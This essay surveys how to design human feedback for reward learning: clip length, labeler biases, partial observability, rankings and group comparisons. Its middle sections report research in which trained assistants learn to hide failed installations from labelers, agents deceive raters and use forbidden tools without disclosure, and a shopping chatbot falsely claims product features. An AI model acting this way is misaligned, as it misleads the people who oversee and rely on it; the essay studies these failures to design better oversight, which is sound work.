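The usual explanation is the peak-end rule, according to which people remember an experience roughly as the average of its most intense and final moments. The rule includes recency, the extra weight people give to whatever came last, and duration neglect, which means that an experience's length hardly affects how people judge it. In a later study of colonoscopy patients, Kahneman and the physician Donald Redelmeier found that remembered pain correlated with pain at the worst moment and in the last few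 minutes, but had little to do with the length of the procedure.

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, point out that this conflicts with a standard assumption in reward learning, that labelers assess each step separately and add up the results accurately. Suppose one robot arm sorts parts steadily for seven seconds, worth 3 points a second, and then fumbles for one second, worth 1 point. Another arm works slowly for six seconds, worth 1 point a second, and finishes with two excellent seconds, worth 5 points each. The totals are 22 and 16, so labelers should prefer the steady arm. Under the peak-end rule, however, the steady arm scores 2, the average of 3 and 1, and the other arm scores 5. A reward model that assumes addition can fit the resulting labels only by valuing steady work too little or a strong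 finish too much. Duration neglect would distort the labels differently, since a car that tailgates for six seconds might get the same verdict as one that tailgates for one.

Bewley and Lecue tried to reduce the problem by showing the two videos side by side on an endless loop with no time limit, so people could review every part many times. They expected this to help partly, but they didn't measure the bias with or without the loop.

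The effect may be small in ordinary clips. People in the cold-water study judged their own pain, while a labeler only watches a robot, and there is little to forget in a second and a half. I expect a larger effect in clips of half a minute. A designer can measure it by pairing clips that contain the same fumble, early in one and late in the other, and are otherwise as similar as possible. If labelers weigh all moments equally, their choices should split about evenly.

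Researchers can also give labelers written instructions on how to weigh the different moments in a clip. In one of the 2017 tasks, a robot arm had to keep its tip close to a target. Christiano and colleagues told labelers that being near for a while and far for a while was worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout. A rule like this makes one good moment at the end less likely to decide the label.

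### One label for the whole attempt or one for each part

If labelers give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down instead of comparing clips, there is a mathematical argument for cutting attempts into parts. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, divide an attempt of $H$ steps into $m$ equal parts, each with its own label. The chance of a thumbs-up is the logistic function of the part's total reward. They then ask how much reward the system loses during learning, compared with the best possible behavior. (They call this loss regret too, but it is a running total over the whole of training, not a score for a segment.) Their upper bound on the loss contains the factor

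$$\exp\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward a step can have. In their simulation, $H$ was 100 and $r_{\max}$ was 0.5. The factor is then about 72 billion with one label per attempt and about 3.5 with 20 labels. They also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor almost this large. In the simulation, the loss did fall rapidly as the number of parts went up.

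This happens because the logistic function is nearly flat at the extremes. Suppose a good attempt earns 10 in total and a mediocre one earns 8. Their chances of a thumbs-up are 99.995% and 99.97%, and it would take roughly 18,000 labels of each to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. If each attempt is cut into ten equal clips, worth 1 and 0.8 each, the chances become 73% and 69%, and roughly 1,000 labels of each are enough.

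Real labelers would probably adapt. After watching a run of good attempts, they may start giving the mediocre ones a thumbs-down, which restores some of the lost information.

The argument also doesn't apply to comparisons, which depend on the difference between two totals. By the Bradley-Terry formula, 88% of labelers prefer a whole attempt worth 10 to one worth 8, but only 55% prefer a tenth of the first attempt, worth 1, to a tenth of the second, worth 0.8. A majority vote over nine of these shorter comparisons would be right 62% of the time. So in this example one long comparison is more accurate than nine short ones, if people judge a long attempt as precisely as a short one. The formula assumes they do, but the peak-end rule is a reason to doubt it.

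Du and colleagues also consider labelers who report the total reward of each part as a number. In this case, the number of parts makes almost no difference, because the random noise in their model comes from the individual steps. Adding up ten part scores therefore gives the same total, with the same noise, as scoring the whole attempt. A person who scores a long video may make quite different errors.

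*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends these results from problems whose situations fit in a small table to much larger ones, and reaches the same conclusions about both kinds of label. It also lets the algorithm cut an attempt into unequal parts, and finds that equal parts give the best bound. For each part, the bound includes a penalty that rises steeply with the part's length, because the total reward of a long part can fall where the logistic function is nearly flat. With rewards of up to 0.5 a step, the penalties add up to 301 for two parts of 10 steps and 1,824 for parts of 15 and 5 steps.

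Equal parts may still be the wrong choice for human labelers. Du and colleagues suggest that labelers can focus on behaviors such as passing through an intersection, reversing or parking. These behaviors vary in length, so dividing a drive into equal parts would cut some of them in half. The bounds don't account for the effort of understanding an incomplete maneuver.

### Showing everything, then asking about the parts

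A labeler can also watch the full trajectory first and then judge it segment by segment. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) use this format in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* to learn which situations are unsafe. The labeler marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happened in it. This rule leaves less to personal judgment than asking whether the segment was unsafe overall.

It also creates a bias that grows with segment length. The method gives every step the label of its segment, then counts a situation as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. Suppose 2% of steps are unsafe and occur at random. In a 10-step segment, a safe step shares the segment with an unsafe one 17% of the time, and the method still classifies it correctly. In a 36-step segment, this happens 51% of the time, so the method will tend to classify safe situations as unsafe.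 More labels don't remove this error, since the labels are all correct answers to the question. Chirra and colleagues prove that only one-step segments are certain to avoid it. However, the error is always on the side of caution, and if the labels cover every situation, a system that is safe by the learned standard is also safe by the true one.

The experiments used single-step clips where obstacles were small and contact was brief, and whole-episode clips in several simpler tasks. In 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, the trained systems came within about 80% of the best run of a system that knew the true safety rule. But a script supplied all the labels, so the experiments don't show whether watching the whole attempt first helps a person.

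It plausibly does, because the labeler knows what each moment led to. But hindsight could also distort the labels. Suppose an attempt has six parts and ends in a crash with a penalty of 10. A labeler who has seen the ending may mark down all six parts, and a reward model that adds up the parts would then count the crash several times. If the reward model assumes that labels reflect regret, marking down the decision that led to the crash is correct, but marking down the harmless parts before it is still a mistake. The wording of the question therefore matters even more in this format than with isolated clips.

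### Comparing whole trajectories

One clear theoretical advantage of full trajectories is that they can remove the disagreement between partial return and regret. If both delivery vans from the coin example finish their drives as well as they can, both measures favor the direct route by 3 points. Knox and colleagues note that the two measures always give the same preferences when both segments start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. They can still disagree when chance is involved, as with a lottery ticket.

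In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) ask for preferences between full trajectories to limit the errors from assuming the wrong preference model. They keep the number of labels manageable by starting from a person's draft of the reward function and using the labels only to correct it.

It is still unclear which moment earned the label. When a labeler prefers the trajectory that the draft reward ranks lower, the correction could raise the reward of the preferred trajectory or lower the reward of the other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favor lowering, because drafts often reward something too much. On benchmark tasks, their method needed substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch, but all the labels came from a simulated labeler that followed the Bradley-Terry formula.

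Bewley and Lecue also have people judge complete attempts, but they make a weaker assumption. They give each step an equal share of its attempt's score, then average the shares for each kind of step across all the attempts in which it appears. If a flight crashes in its last few steps, the crash at first lowers the scores of all the earlier steps too. Those scores can recover only if other attempts begin the same way and land safely.

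I think full trajectories make most sense when attempts are short, when the outcome comes at the end, or when a decent draft of the reward already exists. They work poorly for a long video game in which hundreds of small events matter. For chatbots, the full trajectory is usually a single answer, and the problem with length is how much the labeler has to read.

### A pilot for choosing the length

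Suppose a team is training a sidewalk delivery robot and measures how long labelers take to compare pairs of clips at five different lengths. A second group judges the same pairs after watching both episodes to the end, and the team counts how often the two groups agree. In 80% of the pairs, nothing surprising happens later. In the other 20%, one robot cuts a corner at speed and hits something about three seconds after the clip starts. All the numbers in this example are made up.

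| Clip length | Time to judge a pair | Labels per hour | Agreement, ordinary pairs | Agreement, pairs with a later crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4.2 s | 857 | 58% | 40% |
| 1 s | 4.4 s | 818 | 68% | 30% |
| 2 s | 5 s | 720 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 s | 7 s | 514 | 84% | 75% |
| 8 s | 11 s | 327 | 85% | 82% |

For clips of 2 seconds or longer, each extra second of video adds one second of judging time. Below 2 seconds, judging time hardly changes, and shortening a clip from 1 second to half a second saves only 0.2 seconds. The 2017 rule therefore gives a clip length of 2 seconds.

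For this robot, 2 seconds is the worst clip length in the table when a crash follows, because labelers see enough of the fast robot to be impressed but don't see the crash. Half-second clips do less harm because people can barely tell the robots apart. Overall agreement at 2 seconds is 68%, which a team might attribute to ordinary carelessness and try to fix with more labels. Five labels per pair of 2-second clips would take 25 seconds, and the majority would be right 6% of the time on crash pairs. Three labels per pair of 4-second clips take 21 seconds, and the majority is right 84% of the time on crash pairs. On ordinary pairs, the two plans are almost equal, with the majority right 94% and 93% of the time.

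Lengthening the clips from 4 to 8 seconds gains little. Collecting three labels per pair of 8-second clips takes about as long as collecting five per pair of 4-second clips. With the longer clips, the majority label is right in 91% of crash pairs, up from 90%, but in only 94% of ordinary pairs, down from 97%. The team should choose 4 seconds.

People who watch whole episodes can misjudge them too, since the peak-end rule and hindsight may affect them more than people who watch clips. If the simulator or the robot's log records crashes, the team should also check the labels against that record. The two groups should be different people, so that nobody labels a clip while remembering how the episode ended.

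Low agreement in the last column doesn't always mean the labels are wrong. If the team tells labelers to judge only what they see, and the algorithm assumes partial return, a labeler can be right to prefer the fast robot in a clip that ends before it crashes. In that case the team should check that enough of the sampled clips contain crashes, and that labelers vote against those clips.

The best length may also change during training. Chirra and colleagues labeled single steps in their driving tasks because an untrained driver was so unsafe that every long segment would have contained a violation. A better driver makes fewer mistakes, so labels on longer segments can distinguish good driving from bad, and some of the remaining mistakes may take longer to show their effects. A team that ran its pilot on clips from early in training should repeat it once the policy has improved.

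## Showing enough for the labeler to judge the outcome

A clip that runs to the end of the task can still leave out information the labeler needs to judge the outcome. The camera may be behind the robot, or the labeler may read an AI agent's final message without seeing the commands the agent ran first. This problem is called partial observability. The labeler sees only part of what happened and has to guess the rest, so the label depends on that guess as well as on what the labeler wants.

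### How labelers fill in what they can't see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, treat the guess as a belief. A trajectory $s$ produces an observation $o$, such as a log file, and the labeler sees only $o$. For every trajectory $s'$ that could have produced it, the labeler has some probability $B(s' \mid o)$ that this is what happened. If $G(s')$ is the true return of $s'$, then $s$ looks to the labeler as if it were worth

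$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G(s')$$

This is the expected return under the labeler's belief. The labeler then chooses between two samples by the usual logistic formula, with these expected returns in place of the true returns.

In the paper's main example, an AI assistant installs drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a package that lets programs compute on the card. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points. The assistant can also run the CUDA installation with a setting that discards error messages, but a failure then loses 6 points because people dislike hidden errors.

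Suppose the log shows the drivers but not CUDA. Either the assistant stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1, or it tried CUDA, failed and discarded the error, for a total of −5. A labeler who thinks the two are equally likely will value the log at their average, −2. An openly logged failure totals −4, so the labeler will rate the hidden failure higher even though its actual total is lower.

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the averages are:

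| What the assistant does | True average | Average as the labeler sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the drivers and stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and throws away any error | 3 | 4.5 |

The standard algorithm assumes that the labeler saw everything, so it trains the assistant toward the highest number in the last column.

This can happen even when the labeler is suspicious. Someone who is 80% sure that the short log hides a failure still values it at −3.8, which is better than −4. Hiding errors remains the higher-valued choice until the labeler's suspicion passes 5/6, or about 83%. Lang and colleagues trained an assistant in this tiny world on labels from a simulated labeler, varying the labeler's suspicion and the penalty for hiding errors. The assistant's behavior switched exactly at the calculated thresholds.

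### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The paper names two ways in which this kind of training goes wrong. Both definitions use the labeler's error about a trajectory, split into overestimation and underestimation:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)) \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. Its average errors are $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$, its true average return is $J(\pi)$, and its average return as the labeler sees it is $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$.

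A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to some reference policy, if labelers overestimate it more and it also looks better to them:

$$\bar E^+(\pi) > \bar E^+(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Throwing away errors fits this definition. The installation fails half the time, and each failure looks 3 points better than it is, so the labeler overestimates by 1.5 points on average, compared with 0 when the assistant logs errors. The definition doesn't require the assistant to intend to mislead anyone.

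A policy shows overjustification if labelers underestimate it less but it achieves less:

$$\bar E^-(\pi) < \bar E^-(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who uses the whole weekly meeting to go over last week's work. The advisor ends up better informed, but there is no time left to plan the next steps.

This can happen to the assistant too. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the labeler is 90% sure that a log without CUDA hides a failure. The best policy is to install the drivers and stop, for a total reward of 1, but the labeler estimates its total at −4.4. Trying CUDA with full logging averages −2.5, which the labeler estimates correctly. Training therefore produces an assistant that keeps attempting an installation that usually fails, to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

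A more trusting labeler wouldn't fix this. When the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, stopping is the best policy. No level of suspicion makes it look best to the labeler, because trying CUDA with errors thrown away leaves the same log as stopping if it fails and a better log if it succeeds.

In another of the paper's examples, a lack of output has the opposite meaning. The assistant has installed the programming language Python and can also install NumPy, a library that installs without any message unless something goes wrong. A success earns 5 points, or 4 if it produces a verbose log, because nobody wants to read one. A failure loses 1 point. With even odds of success, a quiet attempt averages 2 points, a verbose one 1.5, and no attempt 0.

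The verbose attempt looks best to a labeler who thinks silence means success only 10% of the time. A labeler who thinks silence means success 90% of the time values making no attempt at 4.5 points, so the assistant learns to skip the job.

### What the theorem proves

Suppose that a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks best to the labeler but isn't truly best, and that a truly best policy $\pi^*$ doesn't look best. Lang and colleagues prove that $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$. The proof is short. By the definitions,

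$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi)$$

Going from $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ grows. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must rise, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimation must fall, which is overjustification.

The link to RLHF also assumes that a given trajectory always looks the same to the labeler, that the supply of comparisons is unlimited, and that labelers compute expected returns and make only the random errors that the logistic formula allows. Lang and colleagues argue that these assumptions are optimistic and that real labelers will do at least as badly. The theorem also covers direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. It doesn't measure how much return the training loses.

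The analysis also assumes that the labeler's belief doesn't change with the policy that produced the sample, and a task designer can do something about this. If labelers knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$. A labeler who knows that this assistant always tries CUDA and always throws away errors will read a log without CUDA as a failure, value it at −5, and give the policy its true average of 3.

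Something similar happens with real language models. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) studies agents whose raters don't see the whole interaction. In two of its three tasks, role-playing and online shopping, the models already deceived raters before further training. Reinforcement learning for task success then raised the deception rate to nearly 100% in all three. In the remaining task, searching for answers, some agents used forbidden tools without disclosing it. The paper's training method reduced deception to almost zero, and in the search and shopping tasks it also produced the most successes without forbidden tools.

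### When the labels still reveal what people want

Labels from a partial view can still be useful. In OpenAI's experiment, a robot hand hovered in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp an object. Lang and Forré (2025) point out in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that a developer who knows the labeler believed the hand was grasping the object can credit the good label to grasping rather than hovering.

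Whether this recovers the true return depends on which trajectories look alike. Let $\mathbf{B}$ be the operation that turns true returns into returns as the labeler sees them, and $\boldsymbol{\Gamma}$ the one that adds up rewards into returns. Lang and colleagues prove that, if the developer knows $\mathbf{B}$, unlimited labels determine the return function up to a constant and up to any element of

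$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$$

The ambiguity is the set of all changes to the returns that some reward function could produce and that average to zero under the labeler's belief, whatever the labeler sees. If zero is the only such change, the labels are enough.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to throw away errors. If the labeler thinks both cases are equally likely, we can raise the value of success with errors thrown away from 11 to 19 and lower the value of success with honest logging from 11 to 3 without changing any label, because the average is still 11. But a reward model with these values gives hiding errors an average of 7 and honest logging an average of −0.5. More labels of the same kind can't rule out this reward model.

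The NumPy example has none. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0, a failed NumPy attempt without Python is worth −1, and Python followed by a failed attempt is worth 0. A failure then lowers the value by 1, so Python alone must be worth 1. The labeler can see all of these events clearly. If a labeler thinks a silent log means success half the time and Python alone the other half, and values the log at 3.5, a quiet success must be worth 6, because the average of 1 and 6 is 3.5.

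In four simulated settings, standard RLHF never found the best policy. An algorithm given the labeler's belief found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck because ambiguity remained. They also prove that without ambiguity, a small enough mistake about the labeler's belief causes only a small error in the inferred return. If ambiguity remains, some return functions that fit the labels lead to even worse behavior than ignoring the problem.

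Nobody has a probability for every possible history of a computer, so Lang and Forré assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid, simple or insecure. In one of their examples, a labeler reviews four pieces of code. Only one has a security hole, and the labeler misses it. The labels fit a reward function that rewards security holes just as well as one that penalizes them, because the labeler never reacted to a security hole.

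Adding a fifth piece of code, with a hole that the labeler does notice, solves the problem. The labeler still misses the other hole, but if the developer knows which holes the labeler noticed, the labels reveal how bad a hole is. For a designer, this is a reason to make sure that labelers clearly see each important kind of failure at least some of the time. (Turning such a model into a practical correction is a separate problem.)

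### Whether people's beliefs shape their labels

All this assumes that beliefs about unseen events change labels in a predictable direction. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang tested the related claim that labels depend on how people think the environment works. They had 211 people, nearly all from Arizona State University, help an elf plan a route to a cookie across a map full of holes.

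Half of the viewers saw maps with grass, and half saw maps with ice. Everyone then read either that the ground was stable and the edges of the holes were completely safe, or that the tiles were slippery and sloped toward the holes. The goal stayed the same, and viewers never saw the elf walk a route, so they couldn't learn from the result.

The researchers drew the routes using a penalty of 1 for each step, a penalty of 100 for a hole, and a one-in-three chance of slipping at an edge on slippery ground. A shortcut that saves four steps by passing one edge tile gains 4 points on stable ground but loses an average of about 29 on slippery ground. As with the cliff road, people with different beliefs about the ground should choose different routes.

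The messages shifted people's ratings of the danger by 1.3 standard deviations on grass and 0.9 on ice, and shifted their feedback by about 1 standard deviation on both. If people avoid a safe shortcut because they think it is dangerous, the algorithm may learn that they prefer longer routes. People gave feedback in three ways: choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a better shape, and placing obstacles so that the elf had to replan. The study found no significant difference between these, so switching from comparisons to corrections probably won't remove the problem.

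The evidence for modeling beliefs is weaker than the evidence that beliefs affect feedback. The danger rating accounted for only about 55% of the messages' effect on feedback on grass and 33% on ice. The rest may come from beliefs that one rating on a five-point scale doesn't capture, or from people going along with a message that began "Relax" or "BE CAREFUL". The study also didn't test whether people calculate expected returns, and its two messages were far more extreme than most real misunderstandings.

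### Judging before the consequences appear

A labeler can also see the whole interaction and still not know how it turned out. This is common with advice. A shopping assistant's answer may look excellent until the television arrives without the feature the customer asked for. If the labeler rates the answer before the delivery, training rewards the assistant for saying that the television has the feature, even though it doesn't.

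*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which labelers see the consequences of the chatbot's advice before they judge the conversation. After the chatbot gives its advice, a language model simulates the customer's decision and what follows from it.

In the main experiment, a chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. The true score was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price among the suitable ones divided by the price paid. A large language model played the customer and supplied the training labels, comparing conversations either right away or after learning the outcome.

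With immediate labels, satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim products had features they lacked, such as 8K resolution. With hindsight labels, satisfaction and the true score rose together.

Liang and colleagues then tested finished chatbots on 200 people, half with each version. Participants shopped with the chatbot's help, rated it, learned whether any product they had bought met their requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, which gives the regret rate in the table. (This is regret in the everyday sense.)

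| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | True score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate labels | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Labels with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first column of ratings matters most for task design. People who rated right after the conversation liked the two chatbots about equally, and their ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate labels had no significant correlation with the true score. Collecting more of these ratings wouldn't have revealed which chatbot was misleading people.

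The study used only ten shopping scenarios with answers written in advance, although the hindsight version had a better true score and a better later rating in all ten. People tested the chatbots but didn't supply the training labels, so it is unclear how well human labelers would use simulated outcomes.

The simulated consequences may be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that the errors don't depend on what the chatbot says, as long as the simulator has no access to the conversation when it determines what a product is like. The chatbot then gains nothing by describing a product too favorably, because the description doesn't change the outcome that the labeler sees.

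This answers only part of the objection. Suppose the simulator wrongly predicts that cheap laptops last as long as expensive ones. The chatbot can't cause that error, but training will still teach it to recommend cheap laptops, and every labeler who sees the same simulation will make the same mistake. In the shopping task, the outcome depended only on whether a product had a feature. For medical or career advice, the simulator would have to predict years of events. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long chains of cause and effect.

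Even with an accurate simulator, a single outcome can reflect luck more than the quality of the decision, as with the lottery ticket. Showing labelers the results of 20 simulated runs would reduce this problem.

### Giving the labeler a better view

The case for the following remedies rests on the models above, not on experiments that compared labeling screens.

A designer can list the failures that matter and ask whether each one would change what the labeler sees on the screen. If it wouldn't, the labeler needs another view, such as a side camera for the robot hand or a line stating whether each of the software assistant's commands succeeded. That line would fix both CUDA problems, since labelers could tell a hidden failure from a decision to stop. Making labelers more suspicious discourages hiding failures, but it also makes honest stopping look bad.

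The extra record has to come from something the agent can't edit. Lang and colleagues don't analyze cases where an AI system tells people about its own results, such as one that manages someone's savings and reports gains that don't exist. A summary written by the agent could be false in the same way. Extra detail can also make the result of the task harder to find, because labelers skim, so the screen should put the result above the full log.

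Checking full records for every sample may be too expensive. Lang and colleagues mention mixing labels from full views with cheaper ones from partial views, but a few full views may not be enough to remove the incentive to hide errors. In the CUDA example with even odds, a labeler would score a hidden failure −2 from the log alone and −5 from the full record, compared with −4 for an open failure. If the reward model averages the two kinds of label, hidden failures score worse than open ones only when more than two-thirds of the labels come from full views. A small number of full records is probably more useful for finding out what the partial view hides.

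Labelers can also use what the team learns from those records. If most logs without CUDA turn out to come from runs with a hidden failure, the instructions should tell labelers that. The instructions should also include facts about the environment, such as whether a floor is slippery, since a few lines of text had a large effect in the elf study. Any example clips should be a representative sample of the system's behavior. Dandekar and colleagues warn that a team could otherwise steer the labels by leaving out failures.

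When the outcome is available, the screen should show it before the question appears. This could be the test results for code, or the object's final position for a robot task. Labelers who see the outcome only after answering may stick to their first answer.

Finally, labelers need a way to say "can't tell from this view". This answer should be separate from a tie, because two equally good attempts need different handling from two whose outcomes the labeler can't see. The software should send a pair marked this way to someone with a fuller view. If it discards the pair instead, the reward model gets no labels on behavior that hides its outcome, and has to extrapolate.

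The button works only when labelers notice that something is missing. The people who approved the false grasp thought they had seen a real one, so they wouldn't have pressed the button. An audit with known outcomes can catch these cases, and if confident wrong answers cluster around one camera position, the camera needs to be moved.

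## How many behaviors to show at once and in what order

Labelers judge a behavior partly by what they see beside it or just before it, even when they have all the relevant information. The same answer may look thorough beside a one-line reply but rambling beside a concise one. The designer must also decide how many behaviors to show in each query. Pairs are standard, but labelers can also rank lists or compare whole groups.

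### Pairs and ranked lists

With text, labelers spend most of their time reading. Comparing a pair of answers takes two readings and yields one label. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors rank 4 to 9 answers at a time to collect comparisons faster for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. A ranking of $K$ answers implies a preference for each of its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers yield 6 preferences and nine yield 36. Collecting those 36 separately would take 72 readings instead of 9.

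But the 36 pairs contain much less information than 36 separate comparisons. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, the preference for A over C adds nothing. There are 362,880 ways to rank nine answers, so a ranking provides at most as much information as $\log_2 362{,}880 \approx 18.5$ yes-or-no judgments. The pairs also share errors. If a labeler misses a factual mistake in the worst answer and ranks it first, all 8 pairs that contain it are wrong, whereas separate comparisons would have given labelers eight chances to notice the mistake.

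When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, learning the particular training answers and doing worse on new ones. Each of the nine answers appeared in 8 pairs, so one pass adjusted the model to the same answer up to 8 times. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. The reward model then predicted new labels much better, and training needed less computing because the model scored each answer only once.

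A developer can also fit the whole ranking without splitting it. The Plackett-Luce model assumes that the labeler picks the best answer from the list, then the best of the rest, and so on. For three answers with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0}\times\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0} \approx 0.49$$

With two answers, the Plackett-Luce model of rankings reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that fitting the whole ranking and splitting it into pairs both converge on the true reward if that reward is a weighted sum of known features. Fitting the whole ranking gives smaller errors once there is plenty of data.

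The proof assumes that an answer is worth the same to the labeler whatever else is in the list, and that people follow the formula as closely with nine answers as with two. The second assumption is doubtful, because someone ranking nine answers has to remember them all or keep rereading. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023), six crowd workers ranked the outputs of 13 language models. Their rankings had an average similarity of 0.54, where 1 means identical, and the researchers suspected that the long lists had lowered the quality.

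InstructGPT's labelers, who ranked up to nine responses at once, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Researchers in an earlier project, which trained its reward model on pairs of summaries, agreed at about the same rate. This is weak evidence that longer lists don't make labels less consistent, because the two projects used different texts. Labelers can also agree on a wrong answer.

A compromise is to use shorter, overlapping lists, as *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) describes. Two lists of five that share one answer cover nine answers and yield 20 pairs, and the shared answer links the two rankings. The paper used simulated annotators, so the best list length for people is still unknown.

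### Comparing whole groups

Short robot clips are easier to compare in large groups than text is, because a labeler can take in several small videos at a glance. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues built an interface with two linked views for comparing groups of clips (*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

The exploration view is a circular chart of all the behaviors sampled in the current round. Software arranges the behaviors in a tree by how similar their movements are. Each segment in the inner ring is one behavior, and the outer segments are progressively larger groups. Colored lines show which behaviors the labeler has already compared, and gray lines suggest further comparisons. The chart leaves out the predicted rewards so that they don't influence the labeler.

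Clicking a segment sends its videos to the comparison view, which holds two groups. The labeler can remove videos or move them between groups before picking the group that comes closer to the desired behavior. The software turns this choice into several labels, each comparing a behavior from one group with a behavior from the other. For groups of 6 and 4, it samples 6 of the 24 possible pairs, matching the size of the larger group, so that every behavior appears at least once. When Kompatscher and colleagues tried using all the pairs, training often got stuck on mediocre behavior.

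When a labeler compares groups of clips, slightly overrating some clips in a group and underrating others produces errors that partly cancel. A camera that hides falls throughout the group still misleads the labeler. Comparing groups can also introduce a new error. If the labeler overlooks a bad clip in a good group, that clip is labeled as better than a clip in the other group.

The researchers trained systems on six tasks, with five runs for each of three simulated labelers. One labeler compared pairs, another compared groups that the software had chosen, and the third simulated a person using the exploration view.

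| Simulated labeler | Average number of preferences | Final return compared with pairs | Normalized return with equal numbers of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 400 | – | 0.58 |
| Groups chosen by the software | 1,209 | 41.3% higher (not significant) | 0.00 |
| Groups chosen by exploring | 690 | 69.34% higher (significant) | 0.92 |

The last column shows that showing behaviors in groups doesn't by itself make each preference more useful. With equal numbers of preferences, groups chosen by the software did significantly worse than pairs. Groups chosen by exploring did better than pairs, but not quite significantly ($p = 0.08$).

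The gain would probably be smaller than 69.34% with people. The simulated explorer knew the true average return of each group and used it to spread its comparisons evenly from the worst behavior to the best, whereas a person has to judge the groups by watching them. The gain also came mostly from three simulated walking and hopping robots. For example, Hopper's final return rose from 1,221 to 2,053, while the returns on two of the simpler tasks rose by about 1%.

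After half an hour of training, ten people with at least a year of experience in reinforcement learning used both interfaces to teach Hopper to move forward. They gave feedback for 21 minutes with each interface, and the researchers balanced which one came first.

The group interface produced 86.7% more preferences than the pairwise interface in the same time, and a smaller share of them contradicted the true reward (10.8% versus 12.8%). In the time the pairwise interface took to produce 87 correct preferences and 13 wrong ones, the group interface produced 167 correct and 20 wrong. However, the software derived the group interface's preferences from fewer human decisions, so one bad judgment can produce several wrong labels. People may also have chosen easier comparisons in the group interface, which could explain its lower error rate.

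The robots trained with groups reached an average return of 1,043, compared with 648 for pairs, and did better in seven of the ten sessions. Because so few people took part, Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim the difference is significant.

Participants found the pairwise interface easier to use. The participant who trained the study's best robot said that the group interface allowed more comparisons "but it was more cognitively demanding". Shi, a co-author, later described the group interface as reducing cognitive load, which doesn't fit these comments. The researchers recommend the group interface for well-trained, attentive labelers and fewer than 200 behaviors per round. Pairs are probably safer for crowd workers who label for ten minutes.

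### Contrast with what came before

Labelers see many behaviors in a row, and each can affect how they judge the next. Wang and Pananjady (2022) studied this effect in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, using circles of different sizes. Crowd workers saw the circles one at a time and placed each in one of ten bands by its size relative to the whole set. They couldn't change earlier ratings.

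In one experiment, 50 workers saw the smallest of five circles first, then three large ones, and then the second smallest. Only 10 workers scored the first and last circles in the right order. Half of the workers remembered afterwards that the last circle was larger than the first, yet 16 of those 25 had scored the pair the wrong way round. When the first and last circles swapped places, 49 of another 50 workers got the order right.

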